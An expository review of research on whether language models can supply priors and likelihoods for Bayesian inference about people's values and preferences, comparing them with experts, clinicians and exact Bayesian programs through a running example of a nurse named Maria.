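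The small gap between Qwen and the experts means little with so few interviews. The standard deviation of Qwen's F1 was 25.7 points. Most of this spread probably comes from differences between interviews, since the average F1 of the eight set-ups ranged only from 41.3 to 49.0, though the paper attributes it to the prompts. If so, the standard error of Qwen's average is about seven points, which is larger than its lead over Llama or Mistral. In the best set-up, the model received the whole transcript and a short profile of the person. In the worst, it received the transcript in pieces and was told to imitate the experts' procedure, starting from the 58 specific values.

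All four models named security more often than the experts did, possibly because the interviewer asked about anxieties. Suppose 90% of people who put security first mention money worries when asked, and so do 80% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, and a model that treats each worry as strong evidence will find security in almost every interview. Kostina and colleagues mention biases from training as another possibility and suggest that the models may offer a useful second view. The data don't show which explanation is right.

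Combining models seemed to help. The researchers merged the rankings from every group of three models by majority vote, by points for each position (the Borda count), or by finding the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements (the Kemeny–Young method). Compared with the average single model, F1 rose by 8.2 to 9.5 points and rank overlap by 7.8 to 10.7. But DeepSeek lowers the average F1 to 46.0, so even the largest gain brings the groups to only about 55.5, slightly below Qwen alone. The best method's rank overlap is about 40.7, which is higher than Qwen's.

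### Agreement and accuracy

When experts disagree, some of them must be wrong, so we can't measure how often a model is right by how often it agrees with them. Suppose three analysts read an interview with Maria and conclude that she puts family first, while three others conclude that she doesn't. Half of them are right either way, so a model that agrees with half of them could be right or wrong.

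The "human ceiling" is also lower than the best possible score. It is the average for one expert, and a combined judgement is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose five analysts each judge statements like Maria's correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 58% of statements, while the majority is right on 84%. An equally accurate model whose errors are also independent agrees with the majority on 63%. It would appear to agree with the experts more than they agree with each other, although it is no more accurate than any of them.

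*What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns against this mistake in a study of emotional support from chatbots. On one scale, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the model judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 or higher. The same effect may partly explain a result in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), where a panel of models agreed with panels of medical experts more closely than a second panel of humans did. The models had another small advantage in the interview study, because Kostina and colleagues scored them against the majority of all six experts but scored each expert against the majority of only the other five, which is a little noisier.

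A majority label doesn't show how divided the experts were. If four of six analysts say that Maria puts family first, the label is the same as if all six had said so. Against that label, a model that gives the statement a probability of 0.67 has a Brier score of 0.11, while one that gives 1.00 scores 0 (lower is better). Against the six separate votes, the first model does better, scoring 0.22 while the second scores 0.33. Separate votes are therefore the better benchmark for a model that is supposed to express uncertainty.

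Still, 0.67 is a share of analysts, and the probability that the statement is true could be quite different. All six analysts read the same transcript, so if Maria spent the interview trying to sound like a devoted mother, she may have misled them all in the same way. Asking her whether she recognises herself in the analysts' reading would be a partial check, but the interview study compared the models only with the experts.

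### Changing the prompt as a measure of uncertainty

Kostina and colleagues also tested whether the models were uncertain about the same values as the experts. For each interview and value, they measured how much a model's answers varied across prompts and how much the experts' answers varied from person to person, then correlated the two. Qwen had the highest correlation, at 0.457 (95% interval 0.345 to 0.579).

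Part of this correlation may come from obvious cases. If nobody names hedonism in an interview about children's schooling, neither the model nor the experts show any variation on it. A model can get a positive correlation by identifying which values are clearly absent, even if it can't identify which of the others are ambiguous.

Typical variation was lower for Llama and Qwen than for the experts, which the paper interprets as overconfidence. The experts' figure was 0.252, with a 95% interval from 0.155 to 0.338, and only Llama's falls outside that interval. DeepSeek matched the experts' variation almost exactly but chose values less accurately than chance, so matching the experts' variation is not evidence of good judgement.

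Variation across prompts probably doesn't measure uncertainty at all. As with repeated sampling, a model that is quite uncertain about Maria may still give the same answer every time. Another model might change its answer because one prompt contains the word "objective", and that change would reflect the wording rather than anything about Maria. The prompts also differed in the evidence they gave the models, since only some included a profile of the interviewee.

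Experts disagree partly because they differ in training, background and what they noticed in the transcript. Eight prompts to one model don't reproduce those differences. Even separate models may resemble each other more than experts do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models and experts assessing papers on microbes and cancer, and found that the models tended to point out the same limitations, while the experts generally pointed out different, complementary ones.

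A more direct test would be to ask a model for the probability that each value belongs in a person's top three, then compare that probability with the share of experts who put the value there. The interview study allows this, and it would give a number that can be used in Bayes' rule.

### Priors stated as distributions

Statisticians who need a prior for a quantity, such as the share of nurses who put family first, may ask experts to describe a whole distribution. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of models in this role. They reused questions from an earlier study in which six psychologists had described the effect sizes and correlations they considered typical of their fields. Models answered these questions while playing an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, with or without a standard procedure for eliciting priors.

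Most models' priors for effect size were centred on a difference between groups of 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4's were centred on about 0.5. Asking a model to play an expert in a different subfield did not noticeably change its priors. For correlations, the models' priors bore little resemblance to the psychologists'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric distribution with one peak, and the other models gave lopsided "bathtub" shapes with most of the probability near the two ends. Selby and colleagues compared the distributions by looking at graphs and did not measure how far apart they were. The psychologists' priors were also opinions about what is typical, and their accuracy was not checked.

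A second experiment measured how confident the models' priors were, using 25 questions about proportions in fields such as healthcare and education. The models gave each prior as a beta distribution with parameters α and β. This distribution has a mean of α/(α + β) and carries about as much weight as α + β observations. GPT models gave more confident priors than Llama models, and Mistral 7B occasionally gave a value of α above 1,000.

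A prior's weight affects how much real data change the estimate. Suppose one model gives a prior of Beta(6, 4) for the share of nurses who put family first, and another gives Beta(600, 400). Both have a mean of 0.60. A survey then finds that 45 of 100 nurses put family first. The first estimate falls to 51/110, or 0.46, but the second falls only to 645/1,100, or 0.59. The second prior is so narrow that even a sound survey of this size barely changes the estimate.

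In their third experiment, Selby and colleagues asked language models for the typical December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities and compared the answers with weather records. They calculated how many days of real data a simple statistical model would need to predict the weather better than the elicited prior. In many cases it needed only two days, the minimum for calculating a spread, so those priors were almost useless.

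Later work has found the same overconfidence in newer models. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that the more confident priors models suggested were often worse than their weaker ones. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about populations, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models gave an estimate and an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

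Larger models did better, but more reasoning gave no consistent improvement. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 9.5%. The estimates themselves were often useful, especially on personality, the subject closest to values. There they beat a fixed guess of 50% in 88.9% of comparisons, though such a guess is easy to beat when the trait is rare. In a small trial, letting the models search the web made their answers worse overall.

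Hobor and colleagues widened the intervals using conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, this method divides each of the model's errors by the width of its interval, then finds the number that 95% of these ratios don't exceed. Suppose that number is 1.8, and a model estimates the share of nurses who put family first as 0.60, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.65. The corrected interval extends 1.8 × 0.10 = 0.18 on either side of the estimate, from 0.42 to 0.78. The correction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but it needs known answers to similar questions, which are scarce for values that surveys don't cover.

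### Priors for predictive models

The priors in *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) are on the coefficients of simple predictive models, which show how much each feature affects a prediction. In a model of yes-or-no outcomes, a coefficient is the amount a feature adds to the log odds, so it plays much the same role as a log likelihood ratio. For example, if having young children adds 1.10 to the log odds that a nurse puts family first, it triples the odds.

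The method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the two parts of a prompt ten times each, giving 100 combinations.
2. For each combination, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient.
3. The prior for a coefficient is a mixture of the 100 resulting bell curves, with randomly chosen weights.
4. Bayes' rule updates this prior with whatever real data are available.

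Capstick and colleagues tested priors from three language models on one artificial dataset and five medical ones. The most convincing test used private data on urinary infections in people with dementia, which can't have been in the models' training text. The data covered 371 labelled days from 78 people. With the language models' priors, the predictive model reached an accuracy after about 15 labels that otherwise took 220 more days of labelling. Adding three sentences of expert knowledge, such as that people with an infection wake more at night, improved the predictions further, though only slightly for GPT-3.5, whose priors already reflected these links.

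The model's priors were compared with a vague prior centred on zero, not with a human expert's estimates. The results therefore show that the model's priors can be better than almost no information, but not that the model can replace an expert. In a laboratory example from *HapBO* (2026), a model's prior alone did not help the search for the best experimental settings, but one informative sentence from a human expert more than halved the number of trials needed.

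Zou and Liu (2026) ran a harder test in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, comparing model priors with the best standard statistical methods, most of which learn from the data how far to trust each coefficient. On 18 outside problems with 20 training examples each, priors from a small Gemini model clearly improved predictions on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They made predictions 8.8% to 57% worse on four and made little difference on the other eight. The priors also helped on New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the model to have memorised, but this advantage was gone by 100 training examples.

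In one part of the study, Zou and Liu described three physical and economic problems to a model without giving the formulas, then compared its coefficients with those the formulas imply. The model got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave zero to every irrelevant one, but the sizes were inaccurate. None of the problems concerned values, so the result suggests only by analogy that a model is more reliable about whether refusing overtime is evidence that someone values family over pay than about whether the likelihood ratio is 2 or 5.

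Rephrasing the prompt many times, as AutoElicit does, may also add little. The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated samples, paraphrases and two companies' models, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. A prior based on a hundred rephrasings can therefore look well researched even when the answers all share the same error. The remedy that worked best in the outside tests was to mix the model's prior with a weaker one, weighting each by how well it fitted the data.

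### Recovering a prior that the model doesn't state

The prior a model outputs when asked for one may differ from the one it uses to make predictions. Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make the medical predictions, worked out which coefficients would explain them, and found that these differed from the ones it had given when asked. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses a chain of inferences, a method psychologists had already applied to people, to estimate the prior without asking the model for it.

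In this example, the unknown is how long men live. GPT-4 is given a man's current age and predicts his lifespan. The program then picks a random age between 1 and that prediction, and prompts GPT-4 again with it as the age of a new man. Each prediction depends on both the given age and the model's prior. The influence of the starting age fades as the chain continues, so the later predictions should be samples from the prior.

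The original figures for Maria show why. Suppose a model with a prior of 0.60 concludes that a nurse puts family first. The program uses that conclusion to generate evidence about a new nurse, who refuses with probability 0.75 and accepts with probability 0.25. The model then has a 0.82 probability of concluding that the new nurse puts family first if she refuses, and a 0.33 probability if she accepts. The overall chance of that conclusion is 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.33, or about 0.70. Over the next rounds it falls to 0.62, then 0.61, and settles at 0.60, the prior. A chain that starts from the opposite conclusion settles at the same value.

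This method works only if the model samples its conclusions in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If it always chose the more probable answer, it would conclude "family" after every refusal and "pay" after every acceptance. The chain would then settle at 0.50, and the researcher would report the wrong prior. The evidence must also come from the likelihoods that the model uses. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their method assumes models are approximately Bayesian, and the errors in updating described earlier give some reason to doubt that assumption.

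Researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 on tasks for which psychologists had already recovered priors from ordinary people. For everyday quantities, including lifespans, film takings and baking times, GPT-4's most common values matched people's, although the rest of the distribution sometimes differed. For the reigns of Pharaohs, GPT-4 was more accurate than people, who tend to assume modern lifespans, so closer agreement with them would have made its prior worse. The researchers made these comparisons by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs.

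In the coin-flip task, GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated the coin's probability of heads, which the program used to generate the next ten. The estimates clustered near 0 and 1, as people's had. But a model that repeated the frequency it had just seen would produce a similar pattern, because after ten heads it would estimate 1, and every later flip would be heads. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 expects coins to be extremely biased.

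Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, use token probabilities instead of a chain. They treat the log odds that a model gives to the possible answers as the sum of three parts:

observed log odds = prior log odds + effect of the evidence in the prompt + noise

If the prompt contains no evidence for any answer, the second part disappears. The estimated prior is then essentially the average log odds over many prompts, pulled slightly toward an even split. In a first test, three small models had to say how far somebody had shifted the alphabet to encode a string of random letters. Every shift was equally plausible, but the two Gemma models favoured small ones.

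The second test used questions about social groups that a reader can't answer from the information given. A model could choose the stereotyped person, the other person or "unknown". The usual bias score amounts to the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. One model might give the three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and another 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. Both would have a bias score of 0.10, although the second would answer "unknown" four times as often. Cheng and colleagues found such differences. For example, one Gemma model had similar scores for disability and religion, but it answered "unknown" most of the time only for religion.

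The same approach could show whether a model's prior for Maria changes when the prompt mentions only her religion, but not whether the change is justified. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare models with people, and a survey might find a real difference between religious groups.

### Likelihood ratios from clinicians and GPT-4

Experts seldom state likelihood ratios, except in forensic science. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a division of labour in which the forensic expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. The paper doesn't compare experts with language models.

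Medicine allows an indirect comparison, because a doctor's estimates of the probability of a disease before and after a test imply a likelihood ratio. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 clinicians had answered in an earlier survey. They ran each case 100 times and compared the answers with scientific reference values. The paper reports only probabilities, so each ratio in the table is the odds after the test divided by the odds before it. The ratios for GPT-4 and the clinicians use their median answers, and the reference ranges are calculated from the corresponding ends of the published ranges.

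| Case | Test result | GPT-4 | Clinicians | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Positive | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Pneumonia | Negative | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Breast cancer | Positive | 8.6 | 19 | 15–33 |
| Breast cancer | Negative | 0.20 | 1.0 | below 0.25 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | Positive | 72 | 21 | 2–3 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | Negative | 1.7 | 0.47 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Suspected urinary infection | Positive | 26 | 16 | about 9 |
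| Suspected urinary infection | Negative | 0.15 | 0.21 | about 0.1 |

The ratios are rough because a small change in a low probability can alter them greatly. For breast cancer, the published median for GPT-4 before the test is 1%, but both quartiles are 2%, and using 2% would halve both of its ratios. Even so, GPT-4 and the clinicians both overestimated the strength of a positive result in three of the four cases, and GPT-4 overestimated it more. In the ischaemia case, GPT-4's median probability rose from 3% to 5% after a negative result, which should have lowered it.

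The breast cancer case shows why it helps to separate the prior from the likelihood ratio. After a positive result, the clinicians' median probability was 50%, far above the reference range of 3% to 9%. Their likelihood ratio was reasonable, and the error came from their prior, which was 5% when the correct figure was 0.2% to 0.3%. GPT-4's answer of 8% was within the reference range, but only because its prior was too high and its likelihood ratio too low. Anyone scoring only the final probability would have judged GPT-4's reasoning correct.

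In a fifth case, a purely statistical puzzle, GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 2%, while the clinicians' median was 95%. Rodman and colleagues also report that GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' in every case after a negative result, and before the test in every case that asked for an estimate then. GPT-4's answers varied less, which can lower average error even when the typical answer is worse. In the suspected infection case, GPT-4's median before the test was 26% and the clinicians' was 20%, while the correct answer was at most 1%. The clinicians' average error was still larger because some gave very high figures. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models may not make the same errors, but later comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

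No published study appears to compare likelihood ratios from models and experts for value statements. The nearest comparison with people, by Vitali and Banaji, involved lay people and jobs. Nearly all of the models' ratios for a pilot and a flight attendant were infinite, compared with about a quarter of people's.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask experienced ward managers how many of 100 nurses who put family first would refuse Friday overtime, and how many of 100 who don't put family first would refuse it, then ask a model the same questions. It would be harder to decide who is right when the answers differ. Rodman and colleagues had reference values from medical research, but the managers have only seen who refused and had to guess why. If the managers and the model both overlook nurses who refuse out of habit, their likelihood ratios could agree closely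 and still be wrong.

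## Likelihoods tested on people's choices

A ward manager who estimates that 75 of 100 nurses who put family first would refuse Friday overtime is judging a likelihood from experience. Economists and psychologists more often calculate it with a formula based on utility, a number for how much a person values an option:

P(option j) = exp(β × U_j) / [exp(β × U_1) + … + exp(β × U_n)]

U_j is the utility of option j, n is the number of options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always pick the best option. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version without β and traces it to work by Luce in 1959. Under this formula, mistakes are common when two options have nearly the same utility and become rare as the gap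 grows.

With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility. Suppose refusing overtime is worth 1.1 units more to Maria than accepting it if she puts family first, and 1.1 units less if she doesn't. With β = 1, she refuses with probability exp(1.1)/(exp(1.1) + 1) = 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The likelihood ratio of her refusal is then 3, the value used so far. Doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling β, so we can't tell from her choice whether Maria cares a great deal or chooses carefully.

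The ratio also depends on what else was on offer. Suppose Sundays off are worth 2 units to nurses who value them and 0 to the others, while every alternative is worth 1 unit to every nurse. Choosing Sundays off over one alternative has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, and choosing them over two has a ratio of 3.7. If the hospital offers nothing else, every nurse takes Sundays off and the ratio is 1.

### Five rounds of flights

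*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can learn a person's preferences from a series of choices. It uses simulated users whose preferences are known exactly. In each round, the user picks one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, so a user with a weight of −1 on price strongly prefers cheap flights. A flight's utility is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, which gives 624 users after excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature.

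In each of five rounds, the model recommended a flight and then learned which one the user chose. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers.

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) compares the models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant. The program starts with an equal prior for all 624 users. Its likelihood is 1 if a user with the given weights would have picked the chosen flight and 0 otherwise. This is the noisy-choice formula with an infinite β, and it is correct here because the simulated users never make mistakes. In one conversation, the user turns down a $370 flight of two and a half hours for a $730 flight that takes longer but leaves later and has no stops. The program then assigns zero probability to every user who cares only about price or only about a short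 journey. It recommends whichever flight is best under the average of the remaining weights. After five rounds, it was right 81% of the time.

None of the eight language models came close, and most improved little after the first round. Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters reached 37% accuracy, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. It did no better when told to reason step by step, given the flights as plain numbers, or allowed 30 rounds of conversation. But these are old models that were not trained to reason at length, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models would do better.

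People found the task hard too. In a version of it with 48 of the simulated users, 720 participants took the assistant's role. They improved significantly between the first and fifth rounds and did better than the small models, but slightly worse than the larger ones and much worse than the Bayesian Assistant. When they had little evidence, many used a simple rule such as recommending the cheapest flight.

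### Teaching a model with educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version of the conversations, called oracle teaching, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

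The table shows accuracy after the last round. The figures come from a regression and appear to be those for Gemma.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37.0% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| Hotels | 36.7% | 53.4% | 66.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.0% | 61.1% | 72.6% |

The models had never seen the hotel and shopping tasks during fine-tuning. Hotels are an easy test of transfer because they also have four numerical features. Web shopping is much harder because it uses descriptions of real products and users who want, for example, a machine-washable shirt, and nobody has written down the full set of possible preferences. The advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching was less consistent on web shopping, and for Qwen the difference was not statistically significant. The fine-tuned models also handled flights with two to eight features. In all these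 tasks, a user with fixed wishes picks from a short list, so the results don't show that the skill carries over to judging a value statement from an interview.

The Bayesian Assistant's guesses are sometimes wrong, but they teach better than the oracle's correct answers. A likely reason is that the oracle's first recommendation depends on information the model doesn't have. Nothing in the conversation points to the right flight yet, so the model can't learn a rule for finding it, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guesses always follow from the choices so far. A model taught by an oracle that made random mistakes 40% of the time barely improved on the original, so errors alone don't help. The Bayesian Assistant's prior mattered less than its updating. Gemma learned best from a version with a uniform prior, but it also learned well from versions whose priors were biased toward or against Gemma's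 own expectations.

### Stated beliefs and recommendations

To recommend a flight, a model must first work out what the user wants and then find the flight that fits. To test the first step separately, Qiu and colleagues asked the models after each round to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5. They turned the models' probabilities for the five ratings into a belief about the user's weights, and a program used this belief to choose flights.

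Before fine-tuning, these belief-based choices were generally more accurate than the models' own recommendations, and the two agreed less than half the time. The models' stated beliefs evidently contained information about the user that their recommendations didn't use. In another test, Gemma's recommendations didn't improve even when it was given the Bayesian Assistant's correct beliefs in words. This supports having a program do the final calculation, at least for weaker models. After Bayesian teaching, the belief-based choices and the recommendations agreed more often for Gemma and Llama. Qwen's recommendations improved after fine-tuning, but the choices based on its stated beliefs did not, so a model can get better at predicting people's choices without getting better at describing their preferences.

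Belief-based accuracy doesn't measure calibration either, because the program uses only the average weight. It would choose the same flights whether a model put all its probability on a price weight of −0.5 or split it evenly between −1 and 0. Only the split distribution would be much use to someone who needs the probability that the user cares strongly about price.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the beliefs inside the fine-tuned models. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read a distribution over the user's weights from Gemma's internal activations, then measured how far that distribution was from the Bayesian Assistant's (0 means identical).

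| | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the last choice | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Distance after the last choice | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's | 84% | 69% |

The model with Bayesian teaching also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave on average 52% of its probability to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to the Assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the model with oracle teaching.

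Tsvilodub and colleagues then copied the first model's internal beliefs into the second. This made the second model's recommendations more Bayesian, but not as Bayesian as the first model's. Oracle teaching therefore left the model with poorer beliefs and a poorer way of using them. The probes show that the activations contain information about the weights, but the model might not state the same probabilities if asked.

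### When the users are people

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated the four features and then picked a flight in each of five rounds, with instructions to follow their ratings. Their choices matched their ratings only 60% of the time.

This is a serious problem for the Bayesian Assistant, which gives every choice a likelihood of 0 or 1. In about 60% of the conversations, at least two of the five choices conflicted with the person's ratings, and a single conflict is enough for the program to rule out the stated preferences permanently. The noisy-choice formula would only lower their probability. Suppose two sets of preferences favor different flights, and people pick the flight that fits their preferences 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. Choosing either favored flight then gives a likelihood ratio of 3 between the two sets,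 the same as Maria's refusal of overtime, while likelihoods of 0 and 1 would give an infinite ratio.

With people as users, the models trained with Bayesian teaching did better than the Bayesian Assistant. Qiu and colleagues found the same with Gemma when simulated users made mistakes in 10% to 60% of their choices, and they conclude that language models are more robust to noise than a symbolic program. But the program's likelihood assumed that users make no mistakes, so a fairer comparison would give it a finite β.

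The original models, which had learned almost nothing from the simulated users' choices, did surprisingly well with people from the start. Most people like cheap flights, and the models' priors seem to have reflected this already. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the simulated users to preferences that real people had stated, the original Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%, but it still didn't improve over the rounds. A useful prior can therefore hide a complete failure to update if a test measures only final accuracy.

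The 60% figure doesn't show how noisy people are, because careful choices can look like mistakes when the ratings and weights don't fully capture a person's preferences. Somebody who gives both price and duration the strongest rating may still care three times as much about price, which a five-point scale can't record. The person may also dislike layovers only when the flight is long, which a sum of separate weights can't express.

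With simulated users, none of this can happen, because the researchers give each user four fixed weights and the user acts on nothing else. The true preferences are always among the 624 candidates. A simulated Maria would have a weight on family time, and the experiment would measure how quickly a model finds it. It couldn't show whether the real Maria has a stable preference of this kind, whether it explains her refusals, or whether she would stand by it after thinking it over. Even in simulation, choices can't always distinguish one set of preferences from another. A user with a weight of −1 on every feature always picks the same flights as one with −0.5 on every feature, so no number of choices would reveal which cares more.

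### Priors over features and the choice of the next question

OPEN, from Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divides the work differently. A language model handles the words, while a small statistical model keeps the probabilities and decides what to ask. In the main experiment, GPT-4 helped to predict which news articles a person would prefer to read:

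1. GPT-4 proposes ten features of an article that may matter, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The ranking sets a prior for the person's weight on each feature. Every prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and it is wider for features near the top of the ranking.
3. The program considers questions that ask the person to choose between two options, each of which combines two features. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain.
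4. GPT-4 turns this question into ordinary language and writes an example article for each option.
5. The person answers, and Bayes' rule updates the weights. The likelihood is the noisy-choice formula for two options.
6. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 judges which features each one has, and the program applies the weights.

The program can't calculate the posterior exactly, so it keeps a sample of possible sets of weights. After each answer, it gives more importance to the sets that made the answer probable, fits a bell curve to them, and draws a new sample from it.

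Expected information gain is how much an answer will reduce uncertainty on average, measured by entropy. With a prior of 0.60 for Maria, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Asking her to choose between overtime and a free evening, with the usual likelihoods of 0.75 and 0.25, would reduce it by 0.18 bits on average. Asking whether she enjoys time with her family would reduce it by only 0.02 bits if 95% of nurses who put family first and 85% of the others say yes.

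GPT-4 contributes little to the prior. Every bell curve is centred on zero, so GPT-4's ranking shows how much science might matter to a reader, but not whether the reader is likely to enjoy it. OPEN therefore tests whether a model can identify what is worth asking about, but hardly tests whether it knows what people like.

About 40 people took part in each of six conditions. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved more than GPT-4's when GPT-4 read the same answers and predicted the choices, and more than when GPT-4 chose the questions. When people had to interpret the program's raw feature lists without GPT-4's wording, the results were much worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". People's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN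 had learned.

These comparisons add up, over time, each method's gain in accuracy over its own starting point, which favours methods that start badly. OPEN should start at about 50% because its weights are all centred on zero, while GPT-4 may start higher because it can already predict which articles are popular. OPEN's larger gain is good evidence that it learns from answers, but not that its final predictions were more accurate than the other methods' by the same margin.

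*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to estimate a person's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many francs a commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. A program converts these estimates into the centres of bell curves, which form the prior for the weights in the noisy-choice formula. Bayes' rule then updates the curves as the person makes choices.

Suppose the language model estimates that a nurse like Maria would give up €35 of pay for an hour off, and the hospital offers her four hours of overtime at €30 an hour. Refusing is then worth €20 more to her than accepting. If a euro is worth 0.055 units of utility, she refuses with probability 0.75, and if it is worth 0.11, she refuses with probability 0.90. In Agentic-Priors, this conversion rate is a constant that doesn't come from the language model, and it determines how much a single choice counts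 as evidence.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the system on seven datasets of people's choices, mostly from surveys, about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the first choice, its predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those from a prior with no information. Measured by log-loss, the system's prior did as well as a survey of about 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset, but measured by accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about six people on every dataset but one. Leaving out the person's profile usually made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that demographic facts add little to a base rate.

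The study also compared splitting the question with asking it directly. When the language model predicted the next choice directly, with the person's past choices in the prompt, it was never significantly more accurate than updating the stated prior, and it was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. When the model also stated a plausible range for each trade-off, the ranges were too narrow, a familiar weakness. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold before choices could update the prior properly.

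### Likelihoods supplied by the model

OPEN and Agentic-Priors both take their likelihoods from a formula. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, ask the language model for the likelihoods instead. Inverse planning means working backwards from what somebody does to the goals and beliefs that would explain it. Their system, LAIP, proceeds in these steps:

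1. The language model proposes hypotheses about what a person wants, usually 20, and can also give each one a prior.
2. The model considers the person's situation, including what the person can see and which actions are possible.
3. For each hypothesis, a separate prompt asks how likely each action would be if the hypothesis were true.
4. The person acts, and an ordinary program calculates the posterior by Bayes' rule.
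5. The posterior becomes the prior for the next action.

This procedure is very close to the one for value statements. In the first test, a simulated person looks for lunch in a building with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. The person walks past the Chinese one, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. LAIP with GPT-4o gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, LAIP gave the same hypothesis 0.3%.

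In a second test, Gelpí and colleagues used ten different routes and seven language models. With GPT-4o, LAIP's posteriors correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian model. Having a program do the last calculation clearly helped two of the smaller models but made no difference for GPT-4o, which could do the arithmetic itself. As language models get better at arithmetic, more of LAIP's benefit should come from asking about each hypothesis separately.

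The exact model assumes that people take the most efficient route to the restaurant they prefer and make a random move only 1% of the time. This is the right standard for simulated people who behave that way. No human participants took the test, so the high correlation shows that GPT-4o's likelihoods fit an assumption of almost perfect rationality, but it doesn't show that they match how real people behave.

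Results were more mixed on 300 questions from a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment. LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. When the person in the question had a false belief about where something was, LAIP scored 46.6%, below both another inverse-planning system and people, who scored 76.7%.

The example closest to Maria's is about a character called Alice, whose colleague wants to know what food she likes. In three of four scenes, illness or a lack of options keeps Alice from eating what she prefers. LAIP gave a total probability of 0.37 to two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food, while GPT-4o alone gave them 0.05 and mostly inferred that she likes plain food. The likelihoods explain the difference. People eat soup when they are ill whether or not they love Thai food, so the soup has a likelihood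 ratio close to 1. Similarly, if Maria refuses overtime on a day when she has the flu, that should hardly change the probability that she puts family first. A single invented character doesn't show how often the method would get this right for real people.

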